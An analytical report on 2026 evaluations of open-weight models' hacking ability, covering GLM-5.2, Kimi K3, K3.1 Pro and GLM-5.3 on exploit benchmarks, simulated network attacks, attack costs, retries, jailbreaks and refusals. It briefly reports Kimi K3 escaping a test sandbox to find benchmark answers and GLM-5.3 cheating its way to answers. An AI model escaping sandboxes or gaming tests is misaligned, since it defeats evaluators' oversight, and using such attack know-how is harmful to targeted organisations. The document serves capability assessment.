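CAISI's comparison with Opus 4.6 comes from a cyber-only version of its item response model, which combines models' results on ExploitBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond, and the older Cybench and CVE-Bench. GLM-5.2 did worse on the five-domain scale used for V4 Pro's eight-month estimate, where it matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

On capture-the-flag challenges alone, GLM-5.2 scored about 7 points below the 46% that CAISI had reported for Opus 4.6 in May. Each score has an error of roughly 3 points, so the gap could be due to chance, but it is also consistent with GLM-5.2 being slightly weaker than Opus 4.6. The four-month lag is therefore approximate and may be slightly too short.

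CAISI ran a version of the model that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to customers. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, but as with V4 Pro, this check could have missed a fault in how the model worked as an agent.

### AISI's narrow tasks

GLM-5.2's average success rate on AISI's 70 narrow tasks was comparable to those of Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the most capable closed models from four months earlier. This was true at all four difficulty levels, though only roughly for the eight expert tasks. AISI ran each task five times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

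AISI and CAISI reached the same four-month figure with different tasks and different ways of counting tokens, which makes it more credible than either result would be alone. However, both used simple scaffolds that they had not tuned to GLM-5.2.

AISI found V4 Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, a model five months older. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), in his newsletter *Import AI 465*, reads AISI's chart as placing V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which implies a lag of between five and about eight months. Part of the apparent disagreement between AISI's estimate of five months and CAISI's estimate of eight may therefore come from rounding V4 Pro up to the nearest closed model.

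A model can trail the frontier by only a few months and still be much less capable. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2's release, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever measured. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimates that six tasks in its narrow suite would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit.

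GLM-5.2 had caught up with the best closed models from just before that jump. AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether or when later open models will make the same jump. The four-month lag was measured on one model, so a defender in July could not safely assume that an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear in August.

### The simulated network

To test longer attacks, AISI used The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated corporate network. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model AISI tested. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

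V4 Pro did worse, falling below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on the network was therefore longer than the 4 to 7 months that AISI's summary gives for recent open models. The upper figure in that range describes GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the leading closed models nearly completed the attack, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

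| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable closed model on narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 (4 months older) | Opus 4.5 (5 months older) |
| Comparable closed model on The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 (just under 7 months older) | Below Sonnet 4.5 (7 months older) |

The lag may have been longer on the network because attacking it requires using information from one machine on the next, while the narrow tasks are self-contained. The larger token budget doesn't seem to explain the difference, since raising the budget on the narrow tasks had not changed which closed models the open ones matched. The length of the work can't fully explain it either, because the narrow suite includes tasks that would take an expert up to 12 hours, compared with about 20 for the network.

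### Missing skill or missing endurance

GLM-5.2 may have stalled because it lacked the security skill for a particular step or because it could not sustain such a long attack. AISI's record of completed steps is not enough to tell which.

GLM-5.2 seems to have stopped because it lacked a skill it needed, not because it lost track of its plan. It kept up with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stopped, whereas a model that was gradually losing track should have fallen behind little by little. Z.ai also designed GLM-5.2 for long tasks. The Decoder reports that it trails Anthropic's Opus models by only a few percentage points on coding tasks that take hours. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Z.ai reports 81.0% for GLM-5.2 and 85.0% for Opus 4.8.

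On the 70 narrow tasks, however, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level, so any skill that Opus 4.6 had and GLM-5.2 lacked must be one that those tasks hardly cover. Moving between machines is a plausible example.

PortBench also gives some support to the idea that GLM-5.2 lacks endurance, because its tasks are long and Z.ai could not have trained on them. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, even though Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. But PortBench can't be a simple measure of the endurance a network attack requires, because V4 Pro scored about the same as GLM-5.2 on it and did clearly worse at attacking the network.

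Clark reads the longer lag on the network as a sign that open models generalise less well than closed ones, even when their scores look strong. This fits both models' PortBench results. However, Clark's company sells closed models, and poor generalisation describes the stall as much as it explains it. It could mean that a model fails at an unfamiliar technique or that it loses track during an unfamiliar kind of long task.

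Testers could distinguish between the two explanations by starting GLM-5.2 just after the step where it got stuck, with everything it would have learned by then. If it then completed most of the remaining attack, it had probably lacked one skill. If it soon stalled again in several different places, planning would be the more likely problem.

The danger depends partly on why the model fails. If it lacks a single skill, a moderately competent human could get it past that step and let it continue. The network test measures what a model does alone, so it could badly understate what the human and model could achieve together. If the model can't maintain a coherent plan, someone has to supervise it for the whole attack, so it saves the attacker much less work.

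### Why AISI gives the network less weight

AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has few networks, only two in May 2026. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of delaying open-weight releases, repeats this caution when using AISI's results.

The small number of test networks matters more than it would in an ordinary test because the steps depend on one another. If a model can't solve one of the 70 narrow tasks, its average falls by at most 1.4 percentage points. If it can't get past step 11 of The Last Ones, it gets no credit for the 21 steps after it, even those it could have done easily. Ten runs reduce the effect of luck, but they all use the same network. If that network requires something GLM-5.2 is unusually bad at, a hundred runs would still give a misleading result.

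AISI says the results were broadly consistent on its other ranges, so the gap is less likely to be a quirk of one network. GLM-5.2 seems to have been further behind on long attacks than on single skills, though the exact figure of seven months deserves little weight. The network test is closer to what an intruder does, but AISI has better evidence on single skills, and averaging the two lags would hide this.

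### What a better scaffold adds

AISI thought it had only slightly underestimated the open models, but a later study suggests the underestimate may be larger, at least for writing exploits. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) presents a scaffold that coordinates several agents working in parallel and adapts to the stage an exploit has reached. With this scaffold and unchanged weights, GLM-5.2 solved 97.5% of Cybench on the first attempt. It also solved every CVE-Bench task when given a description of the flaw, and 97.5% without one.

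Those two benchmarks are now too easy to tell strong systems apart. ExploitGym, a harder set of long tasks that involve exploiting compiled programs, is more informative. With the new scaffold, GLM-5.2 solved 79 of the 225 tasks the researchers tested, at an average cost of $4.80 per task. In the published baseline, which used Anthropic's Claude Code, it solved 39 tasks in the entire benchmark, so the new scaffold at least doubled the number of successes.

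This shows that the government scores are a poor estimate of the most an attacker could get from GLM-5.2. It doesn't show that the lag behind closed models was shorter than four months, since the same scaffold might help Opus 4.6 just as much. Software that divides up the work and keeps track of the plan can partly make up for a lack of endurance, so if GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones because it lacked endurance, a better scaffold might have taken it further.

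### The cost of an attack

AISI estimated the cost of its runs using each developer's advertised prices. The per-task figures cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt.

| Comparison | 100-million-token network run | Narrow task both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |
| Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |

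On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 cost about 40% as much as Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5. Like CAISI's cost comparison for V4 Pro, these figures leave out failed attempts. The prices for network runs compare equal numbers of tokens, regardless of how far each model got. GLM-5.2 did not reach the end of the network in any of its $46 runs.

V4 Pro's figure of $1.19 depends on DeepSeek's very low price for reread text and on a price cut. At the prices CAISI used in May, 100 million tokens would have cost at least $1.45, the total if all of them were reread. DeepSeek later listed reread input at $0.0036 per million tokens, a quarter of the May price, which would lower that minimum to 36 cents.

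The price has since gone up again. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists reread input for the August version of V4 Pro at $0.022 per million tokens off-peak and $0.044 at peak times. At those prices, rereading alone could cost between $2.20 and $4.40 in a run of that size. V4 Pro would still be far cheaper than Opus, but the exact cost ratio held only briefly.

At AISI's prices, 38 runs with V4 Pro cost as much as one with GLM-5.2. The extra runs help an attacker if failures are due to chance, because one of them may succeed, but they achieve very little if every run gets stuck at the same obstacle. Cheap tokens therefore help most with tasks a model can already do some of the time, such as checking many programs for the same kind of flaw.

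AISI did not run the open models through their developers' services, so its costs may have been different, as would those of an attacker who runs the weights privately. The 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 takes up about 744 gigabytes, so it needs the same class of expensive server as V4 Pro, although an attacker can rent one.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals with 30 requests for help with attacks, such as developing exploits or evading defences, each stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

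CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, and it refused none. Ten is a small sample, since a model that refuses one such task in ten would still refuse none about 35% of the time. But safeguards also did little to impede AISI's tests of either open model, though V4 Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, mostly in reverse engineering.

The contrast probably reflects the stated purpose of each request. People who test defences routinely build exploits for known flaws, and nothing in an ExploitBench task indicates that the user means harm. A model that refused all such work would be useless to them. But an attacker has no reason to reveal a malicious purpose, so the refusals offer the least protection on the kind of work where GLM-5.2 would be most useful.

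GLM-5.2 did better at protecting its own users. In CAISI's simulated office, none of the public attacks that plant malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents hijacked it. It also withstood more rounds of attacks tailored to it than the other open models CAISI tested, though fewer than the closed American ones. This is a clear improvement on DeepSeek's 2025 models and makes GLM-5.2 a safer choice for a company that wants an agent to read its email.

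## Kimi K3 and the first completed network attack by an open model

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2, and published its weights soon afterwards. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost four times as many as GLM-5.2, and uses 104 billion of them for each token. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking skill on 23 July, before the weights were due, and updated it on 12 August. They called the results preliminary because Moonshot's hosting of K3 allowed them to run only a few tests.

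K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both of the main tests but scored far below the best closed models. It also completed the attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten runs, which no open model had done before in AISI's published tests. The table includes the more precise ExploitBench scores that The Decoder took from the assessment's charts.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
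|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Completed runs (of 10) | 1 | 0 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Browser flaws with arbitrary code execution (of 41) | 0 | – | 20 on average |

### Half the network in a typical run

K3's average of 17 steps includes the completed run, which counts as 32, so the other nine runs averaged about 15 steps, a little under halfway.

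The steps also get harder. According to TechInformed, the attack begins with reconnaissance and web exploitation, and later steps include moving between machines, reverse engineering and tampering with the system the company uses to build its software. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that stops at step 15 has done much less than half the work.

Four publicly available closed models had already completed the network. AISI had also reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both AISI ranges, including the one with industrial equipment. The joint assessment covers K3's performance only on The Last Ones.

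One completed run is weak evidence that K3 is better than GLM-5.2. If the two models were equally likely to finish and one of their 20 runs succeeded, there would be a 50% chance that it was K3's. The six-step difference in their averages is stronger evidence, as is *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate evaluation by the AI security company Irregular. Irregular ran its own copy of K3 on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. K3 was the first open-weight model with a verified solve on the benchmark. GLM-5.2 had often completed the reconnaissance or an early exploit but never solved a whole challenge.

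Irregular attributes K3's progress mainly to reliability. K3 kept track of what it had gained, read the output of its tools correctly and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. This makes it more likely that GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones partly because it lacked endurance, although its abrupt stop at step 11 looked more like a missing skill. K3 still had no verified solves on Irregular's hardest suite, which involves open-ended research into flaws in real targets.

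Verification matters especially for K3. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online.

### What retries do to a 10% success rate

A tool that fails nine times out of ten can still be useful to an attacker, who may need only one success. If a single run succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

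K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which suggests a *p* of about 10%. The table compares this with the 60% rate of one of the two best closed models.

| Number of runs | Chance of a success at 10% per run | Chance of a success at 60% per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 3 | 27% | 94% |
| 5 | 41% | 99% |
| 10 | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 96% | over 99.9% |

The closed model is six times as likely to succeed on a single run, but after 30 runs the two models are almost equally likely to have succeeded at least once. The remaining difference is cost. An attacker needs an average of ten K3 runs per success (1/*p*), compared with fewer than two for the closed model. If a K3 run cost about $85, as AISI estimated for Opus 4.6, a success would cost $850 on average, and 30 runs would cost $2,550. That is a small sum for a criminal group, which could also do the runs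 in parallel.

The 10% estimate is very uncertain. One success in ten runs gives a 95% confidence interval for *p* of about 0.3% to 45%, so an attacker might need anywhere from six runs to more than a thousand for a 95% chance of success. GLM-5.2 had no successes in ten runs, which doesn't rule out a success rate as high as 26%, so retries might get that model through the network too.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent. This is reasonable for ten attempts on the same simulated network, where K3 sometimes got through and sometimes didn't, but it may not hold across different networks. Suppose K3 always succeeded on one network in ten and never on the other nine. Its average success rate would be 10%, but an attacker who kept retrying one of the nine would never get in.

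### Why a real company is different

The range has no defenders, so a failed attempt only wastes tokens. Failure is much riskier in a real company, where the intruder may be noticed and locked out.

Suppose that each failed run has a probability *q* of ending the attack for good. Every run then ends in success (probability *p*), in a lockout (probability (1 − *p*)*q*), or in an unnoticed failure, after which the attacker tries again. With unlimited retries, the chance of eventually succeeding is

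*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

With *p* at 10% and *q* at 30%, this comes to 27%, even if the attacker has unlimited runs. If defenders catch only 5% of failed runs, it rises to 69%. The values of *q* are invented, and a real defender might also stop a run that would otherwise have succeeded. But they show why detection is so valuable against a model that needs many attempts, though it would help less against one that usually succeeds the first time.

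Locking out an attacker protects only the company that does it. A criminal who doesn't care which company pays can move on to the next one. If a hundred networks were as weak as the range, a model with a 10% success rate would take over about ten of them on its first attempt at each.

The range's designers also built in a path to the goal and gave K3 its first foothold. A real network may have no such path, and someone has to gain the foothold. But a real intruder may not need all 32 steps, since someone who only wants to steal one database could stop much earlier.

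K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks during the tests. As in CAISI's earlier evaluations, the closed models ran with their outer controls switched off.

### The last rung of exploit development

The last of ExploitBench's 16 flags is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker's own instructions run inside the target program, in this case Chrome's V8 engine. An attacker who could previously only crash the program, read its memory or corrupt its data can then make it do anything it has permission to do. In Chrome, a second sandbox around the whole process would still separate that code from the rest of the computer, so taking over the machine would usually require another flaw.

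Lee and Brumley check for code execution by generating a random name for V8's main thread, the part of the process that runs the JavaScript. JavaScript cannot rename the thread, so the name can change only if the model has run its own machine code there.

In Lee and Brumley's tests without reminders, Mythos Preview gained some control over objects or memory inside V8's sandbox on 35 of the 41 flaws, escaped the sandbox on 21 and executed code on 18. Claude Opus 4.7 gained control inside the sandbox on 12 flaws but never escaped it. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, triggered 16 of the flaws but got no further. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it usually gained its first control over V8's objects within about 40 turns but needed between 110 and 200 turns to finish.

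An average score shows little of this because every flag counts equally. If all 16 flags apply to every flaw, code execution on all 41 flaws adds only 6 points to the score, and the leading models' 20 successes account for only 3 points of their 44-point lead over K3. A model with no working exploits would score 31% if it collected only the five easiest flags on every flaw, while a model with 13 working exploits would score 32% if it collected all 16 flags on those 13 flaws and none on the other 28.

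K3's score of 32% is therefore compatible with very different levels of danger. Its zero for code execution is more informative, but doesn't prove that K3 can never achieve it. A model with a 7% chance of success on each flaw would fail on all 41 about 5% of the time, though 7% would be far below the leading models' 49%.

### GLM-5.2's two scores

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose from 21.4% in CAISI's own report to 24.4% in the joint assessment two weeks later. The increase is probably too large to be due to chance.

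CAISI had left ExploitBench's reminders on in its own tests. Switching them off probably wouldn't explain the rise, because Lee and Brumley found that reminders slightly helped the previous version, GLM-5.1. A different way of combining runs is a more likely explanation. Counting every flag captured in any run, as Lee and Brumley do, can never give a lower score than averaging the runs. If the joint assessment counted this way and the earlier report did not, GLM-5.2's score would rise without any change in its ability. Leaving out flags that don't apply to a particular flaw would have a similar effect.

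Neither explanation is confirmed, so scores from the two publications shouldn't be mixed. K3 leads GLM-5.2 by about 8 points in the joint assessment, but the gap would be 11 using GLM-5.2's older score. Likewise, Opus 4.8's 38.1% from the earlier report can't be reliably compared with K3's 32.2%.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot introduced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026, and its weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It is K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task and reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

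Moonshot also tried to limit the model's hacking skill by removing cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding material. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A week earlier, China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, which may have given Moonshot another reason for caution.

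Constantin reports four percentages from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Each corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test may have only 21 tasks.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

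The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. If the test has 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the cuts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cuts moved K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek's open model to just below it, so Moonshot met its aim on this test. But a developer who follows this rule can still release a very capable hacking model as soon as a competitor has released a slightly better one.

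Most of the gain must have come from training that was not about hacking. This is surprising because models trained specifically to repair software had done badly at attacks in 2025. But K3.1 Pro's training was far broader, and it started from K3, so it presumably kept whatever security knowledge K3 had. The Decoder had suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at exploits. K3.1 Pro's results suggest at least that the weakness came from K3's post-training, since the underlying model was capable of much more.

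K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but never achieved code execution in V8, so Moonshot's test must be easier than the top of ExploitBench or use a looser definition of success. K3.1 Pro's 81% therefore does not mean that it can take over a browser engine. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praises Moonshot's frankness but points out that its announcement is a launch post, not a technical report.

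Now that the weights are public, outsiders can test the released model, but they can't check how much the data cuts achieved because only Moonshot has the version trained without those cuts. Outsiders can also train the released model on their own hacking tasks, which might restore what Moonshot left out. As of early December 2026, neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published an evaluation of K3.1 Pro, so its performance on The Last Ones and ExploitBench is unknown.

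## GLM-5.3 and what more post-training did

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. The two models share a base model, which is the result of the long first stage of training on text, and differ only in post-training. Comparing them is therefore close to a natural experiment on the effect of post-training. New models usually differ from their predecessors in size and training text as well, which makes it hard to tell what improved them. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro allows a similar comparison with K3, but its hacking scores come from Moonshot itself, whereas the US and Japanese governments, a competitor and a security company have all tested GLM-5.3.

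Z.ai has given two figures for GLM-5.3's size. Its co-founder Tang Jie said 743 billion parameters, according to KrASIA, and the model's Hugging Face page lists 753 billion. The difference may come from an extra layer that speeds up text generation, which SemiAnalysis lists among GLM-5.2's features. Press reports give lower figures. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives 700 billion, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion, less than half of either Z.ai figure. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, so a larger model can't explain the improvement.

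### What Z.ai changed

noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". The new training tasks resembled real engineering work, according to news.baeke.info (2026). They had many dependent steps and information that the model could not see at the start, and the model could use codebases, computing clusters and the results of experiments.

Z.ai generated these tasks automatically. One AI agent judged whether each task was solvable, and the system wrote a checking program without seeing the reference solution, presumably so that it would accept any correct answer. Z.ai then searched the model's attempts for ways to earn the reward without doing the work, and closed them. Closing them matters because reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns a reward, including cheating.

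Z.ai had the model practice cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai expected better flaw detection but says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", and it calls the result emergent. "Emergent" is misleading for finding flaws, because Z.ai trained the model to do that. The word may fit turning flaws into exploits better, since the model improved most there, although some of the practice tasks may have involved exploitation too.

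Practice at coding, long tasks and security all increased together, so the comparison can't show which part of the post-training mattered. Moonshot's experiment with K3.1 Pro suggests that general training could account for much of the gain, because that model improved greatly even after Moonshot removed cyber-related data. Post-training can also include distillation from a stronger model, which Graphistry's researchers suspected in GLM-5.2's case.

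### Z.ai's scores

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports results on three hacking benchmarks. ExploitGym has 869 tasks, and the table shows how many each model solved within two hours and within six hours.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
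| ExploitGym, 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 80 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym, where the task is to find an input that crashes a program, but it led Fable 5 by only about 11 of 1,507 tasks, which could be due to chance. It was well behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the two exploit-writing benchmarks. CyberGym no longer separates strong models well, since Opus 4.8 scored less than six points below GPT-5.6 Sol on it but solved well under half as many ExploitGym tasks.

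GLM-5.2 already had a high CyberGym score, which left less room for improvement. Comparing the odds of success instead of raw scores partly corrects for this. GLM-5.3's odds were 1.6 times GLM-5.2's on CyberGym but 3.7 times on ExploitGym with six hours. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of ordinary command-line work, GLM-5.2 scored 4.6% and GLM-5.3 scored 28.3%, about an eightfold increase in odds. The new training seems to have helped most on hard tasks, whether or not they involved security.

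Z.ai's ExploitBench comparison may mix results from different scaffolds. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code, but its scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match those in the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI to the decimal. If Z.ai took them from there, the 30-point gain over GLM-5.2 could be partly due to the change in scaffold. Japan's AI Safety Institute later tested both GLM models with the same settings and found a similar improvement, so the scaffold can't be the main explanation.

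ExploitGym scores also depend on how fast a model runs. Z.ai adjusted the time limits using typical speeds of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. In six hours of continuous generation, GLM-5.3 could produce about 2.5 million tokens and K3 fewer than 900,000. This difference probably accounts for some of GLM-5.3's lead over K3, which solved 70 tasks. An attacker who runs both models privately might get quite different speeds.

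A good scaffold can also do some of what the extra training did, and an attacker could combine the two. NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company, built software that guides a model through procedures based on its experts' experience. It reports that GLM-5.2 solved 93.6% of CyberGym with this software and GLM-5.3 solved 95.0%, so the gap between the two shrank from about 110 tasks to 21. NSFOCUS has an interest in impressive results and may have tuned the software to this benchmark. On ExploitGym, the DoGNAVY scaffold at least doubled GLM-5.2's successes without changing its weights, while Z.ai's post-training more than tripled them.

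### 2,436 reported flaws and a two-week delay

Z.ai also used GLM-5.3 to search real software and reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. They included flaws in operating systems, browser engines and network protocols, and some of the flaws were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). SC Media describes 1,097 of the vulnerabilities as medium-to-high severity, but press reports disagree about this label, so they may not all be dangerous.

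These counts depend heavily on how carefully someone checks the findings. noze points out that the CyberGym researchers' search for new flaws produced 759 crashes but only nine confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities. Z.ai says its figure counts vulnerabilities, not raw crashes, so the company has presumably removed most duplicates and harmless bugs. The best test would be how many findings the projects' maintainers accept and fix.

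Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. During that time it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI says in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that, to their knowledge, no Chinese lab before then had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds.

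Two weeks is a short head start. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Partners could begin scanning their code during the delay, but many fixes would take longer, and users would then have to install them. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

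### Working exploits for browser flaws

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). CAISI ran each ExploitBench task three times and kept the best result. GLM-5.3 averaged about 9.8 of the 16 capability flags, more than the 8.7 that Z.ai had reported.

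CAISI had given GLM-5.2 the same four-month lag, but that model had not matched the large jump in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April. GLM-5.3 was announced four months later, in August, so CAISI's estimate implies that an open model had roughly made the same jump by then.

On 2 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, reported that advanced exploit-writing skill had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this finding on a comparison of GLM-5.2 with two Claude models. Because of reports that GLM-5.3 was much stronger, the institute repeated the test with that model and published the results on 30 October. The test was ExploitBench, with one attempt at each of the 41 browser flaws.

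GLM-5.3 first averaged 0.61 flags out of 16, far below GLM-5.2's 2.80, according to the Japanese news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The model submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 flaws. IPA's AI safety institute, which ran the evaluation, found that its software kept little of the model's reasoning. The institute changed three settings so that the software explicitly requested reasoning mode and returned earlier reasoning to the model at each step. GLM-5.3 then submitted work on every flaw, and its average rose to 8.34.

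| | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average flags per flaw (of 16) | 3.37 | 8.34 | 5.22 |
| Flaws on which it reached tier 3 or higher (of 41) | 5 | 31 | 19 |
| Flaws on which it reached tier 1, the highest (of 41) | 0 | 8 | 1 |

The comparison between the two GLM models is the clearest evidence that the new post-training worked, because both ran with the same corrected settings. GLM-5.3 executed its own code on seven of the eight flaws in the top tier and controlled which instruction ran next on the eighth. If the two models were equally good, the chance of all eight successes going to GLM-5.3 would be well under 1%. In July, Kimi K3 had not executed its own code on any of the 41 flaws.

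The lead over Opus 4.8 is less certain. The institute gave the same 5.22 for Opus 4.8 in its earlier report, so the corrected settings apparently applied only to the GLM models. Those settings raised GLM-5.2's score by a fifth and might have helped Opus 4.8 too.

The first run also shows how badly a test can underestimate a model. The score rose almost fourteenfold with no change in the weights, and a tester who had not read the logs could have concluded that GLM-5.3 was harmless. The institute could not tell which of the three settings mattered most. Losing its earlier reasoning would seriously hamper a model on a long task, because it would have to keep reconstructing its plan from the commands and results.

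The 41 attempts took about 74 hours in total and cost an estimated $679 at Z.ai's prices, or about $97 for each flaw on which GLM-5.3 achieved code execution. GLM-5.3 used an average of 11.3 million tokens to reach the lowest tier for the first time. This was more than Opus 4.8 used, but it cost about half as much, $3.70 compared with $7.26.

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. GLM-5.3 produced working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points even if all the attempts were independent. The test is therefore not good evidence that Mythos Preview was better at the final step, though a larger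 test might find a difference.

As with Kimi K3 on the simulated network, retries would help an attacker only if the failures were due to chance. If the 410 attempts were ten tries at each of 41 flaws, GLM-5.3 might instead have succeeded every time on five flaws and never on the others.

GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview but was still behind the best closed models of September. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored more than 20 points higher on ExploitBench. Code execution in V8 also doesn't show whether a model could get through the rest of a browser's defences. Epoch AI came closer to testing this in its experiment with GLM-5.3 against Firefox and Chrome.

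### Multi-stage attacks

Irregular tested the released GLM-5.3 weights on 13 scenarios from CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks it had also used to test Kimi K3. The scenarios draw on real incidents and require a model to choose a route, coordinate its actions and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

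In the successful runs, GLM-5.3 used its access to one application to reach internal services, opened new routes through the simulated network, and coordinated work on several machines. It also wrote its own tools and repaired them when they failed.

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 did best on separate technical tasks, including some that required several steps and a change of approach, but had never completed a whole CyScenarioBench challenge. GLM-5.3 has the same base model, and more post-training was enough for it to complete three attacks. This supports the view that GLM-5.2's trouble with long attacks came partly from a lack of endurance, although the new training may also have taught GLM-5.3 techniques that GLM-5.2 lacked.

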